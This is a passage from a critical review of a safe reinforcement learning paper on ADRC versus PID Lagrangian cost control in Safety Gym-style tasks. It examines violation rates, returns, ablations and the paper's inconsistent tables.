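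The paper's tables also disagree. The main text gives TRPO's rates on CarPush as 54.86 per cent for the plain update, 44.79 for PID and 29.11 for ADRC. The appendix lists these figures under CarGoal and gives 48.24, 40.05 and 34.75 for CarPush. For DDPG and TD3, the plain and PID results are swapped between the two tables, so it is unclear which did better.

An agent whose average cost is exactly at the limit still has many episodes above it, so a low violation rate is not the same as accurate control. In five of the eight Car and Racecar tasks, TRPO with the PID rule had an average cost between 23 and 26, almost exactly at the limit, while ADRC's average was between 16 and 23. Much of ADRC's advantage with TRPO therefore came from staying further below the limit, which a designer could also do by giving the PID controller a lower limit. The improvement with PPO is more convincing, because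 the PID agent's average cost was above 30 in all eight tasks and ADRC's was lower in each.

### Observer or moving target

An ablation removed one part of ADRC at a time. One version kept the moving target but used the PID baseline's fixed gains, while the other kept the adaptive ω but used the fixed limit as its target. The table gives violation rates in per cent.

| Version | TRPO, CarButton | TRPO, RacecarGoal | PPO, CarButton | PPO, RacecarGoal |
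|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 55.90 | 87.33 | 99.88 | 84.35 |
| PID | 85.15 | 44.60 | 99.88 | 79.25 |
| Moving target, fixed gains | 71.85 | 40.53 | 99.90 | 65.40 |
| Fixed target, adaptive ω | 74.95 | 31.65 | 92.53 | 54.08 |
| Full ADRC | 26.35 | 29.05 | 93.68 | 33.08 |

The paper's summary table swaps the labels of 65.40 and 54.08, which would make the moving target look more important. The labels used here match the longer table and its discussion.

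On these labels, the adaptive gains helped more than the moving target in three of the four columns. The exception was TRPO on CarButton, where each part alone lowered the rate by 10 to 13 points and the two together lowered it by 59. The moving target made no useful difference to PPO on CarButton.

The experiment can't show whether the observer is useful in itself, because the observer works by changing the PID gains. Testing this would require a PID controller with a fixed target and constant gains of the size that ADRC's formula produces, which the paper doesn't include. The printed formula for the fixed-target version also leaves ω out of the proportional and derivative gains. If the code followed that formula, the fixed-target version mostly tested a stronger integral term.

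### How well the PID baseline was tuned

The paper varied only the PID baseline's K_D, using PPO on two tasks, and kept K_P at 0.1 and K_I at 0.01. On CarPush, the violation rate fell from 67.28 per cent at K_D = 0.01, the value used in the main comparison, to 50.55 per cent at K_D = 1, so the larger derivative gain closed part of the gap to ADRC.

Some of the differences in the sweep look like chance, although the paper takes it as proof that PID control is very sensitive to K_D. On CarPush, lowering K_D from 0.01 to 0.001 raised average cost from 35 to 121. If cost rises by 10 over the ten-update delay, the derivative term adds 0.1 to λ at the larger gain and 0.01 at the smaller one. The proportional term adds about 1 for an error of 10, so this change in K_D should hardly matter.

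ADRC's own settings were tested more widely, with three values each for k₁ and k₂ and five for c, and ADRC turned out to need tuning too. With PPO on CarPush, k₁ = 1 gave a violation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 67 for the PID rule and 46 for the plain update in the same test. Changing c from 0.1 to 0.15 raised the rate from 16 to 57 per cent.

### What happened to reward

For the 12 navigation tasks, the paper shows returns only as curves and describes ADRC's as competitive. The K_D sweep gives a few numbers for the PID baseline, whose return was between −2.3 and 0.2 in CarPush and CarButton. The agent had therefore learned almost nothing about its task, and the violation rates in these two tasks compare controllers on robots that mostly fail to push boxes or press buttons.

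The results are clearer on the two speed tasks, Swimmer and Hopper. The table compares average return during training with the return and cost of the final policies.

| Task and algorithm | Training return, PID | Training return, ADRC | Final return, PID | Final return, ADRC | Final cost, PID | Final cost, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, PPO | 32.5 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 22.4 | 16.8 |
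| Swimmer, TRPO | 27.7 | 35.7 | 28.7 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 19.0 |
| Hopper, PPO | 1,366 | 1,156 | 1,466 | 1,520 | 48.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1,448 | 1,081 | 1,038 | 1,384 | 18.7 | 12.9 |

On Swimmer, ADRC cut the final violation rate from 28.02 to 14.16 per cent with PPO and from 37.85 to 12.16 per cent with TRPO. Return fell slightly with PPO and rose by over a quarter with TRPO. On Hopper, ADRC reduced return by 15 to 25 per cent during training but produced better final policies than the PID rule.

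Other comparisons are less favourable to ADRC. On HalfCheetah, an older Lagrangian method called PDO finished with a return of 2,469 and a cost of 5.8. All three ADRC variants did worse on both measures, with returns from 1,642 to 2,394 and costs from 10 to 15. But PDO broke the limit more often during training, in 32 per cent of episodes against at most 9 per cent for the ADRC variants.

ADRC lost reward most clearly in a test with added noise. With TRPO on Swimmer, its training return fell from 35.7 without noise to 22.4, 16.2 and 12.4 as the noise increased. Its violation rate stayed below the PID rule's 35 per cent throughout, which the paper describes as robustness. However, the PID figures match those of its noise-free run, so the test doesn't show how noise would have affected PID. ADRC's pseudocode also has the clipped derivative term that turns noise into extra penalty, and a large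 K_D makes this worse. An agent under a heavier penalty would break the limit less often and earn less reward.
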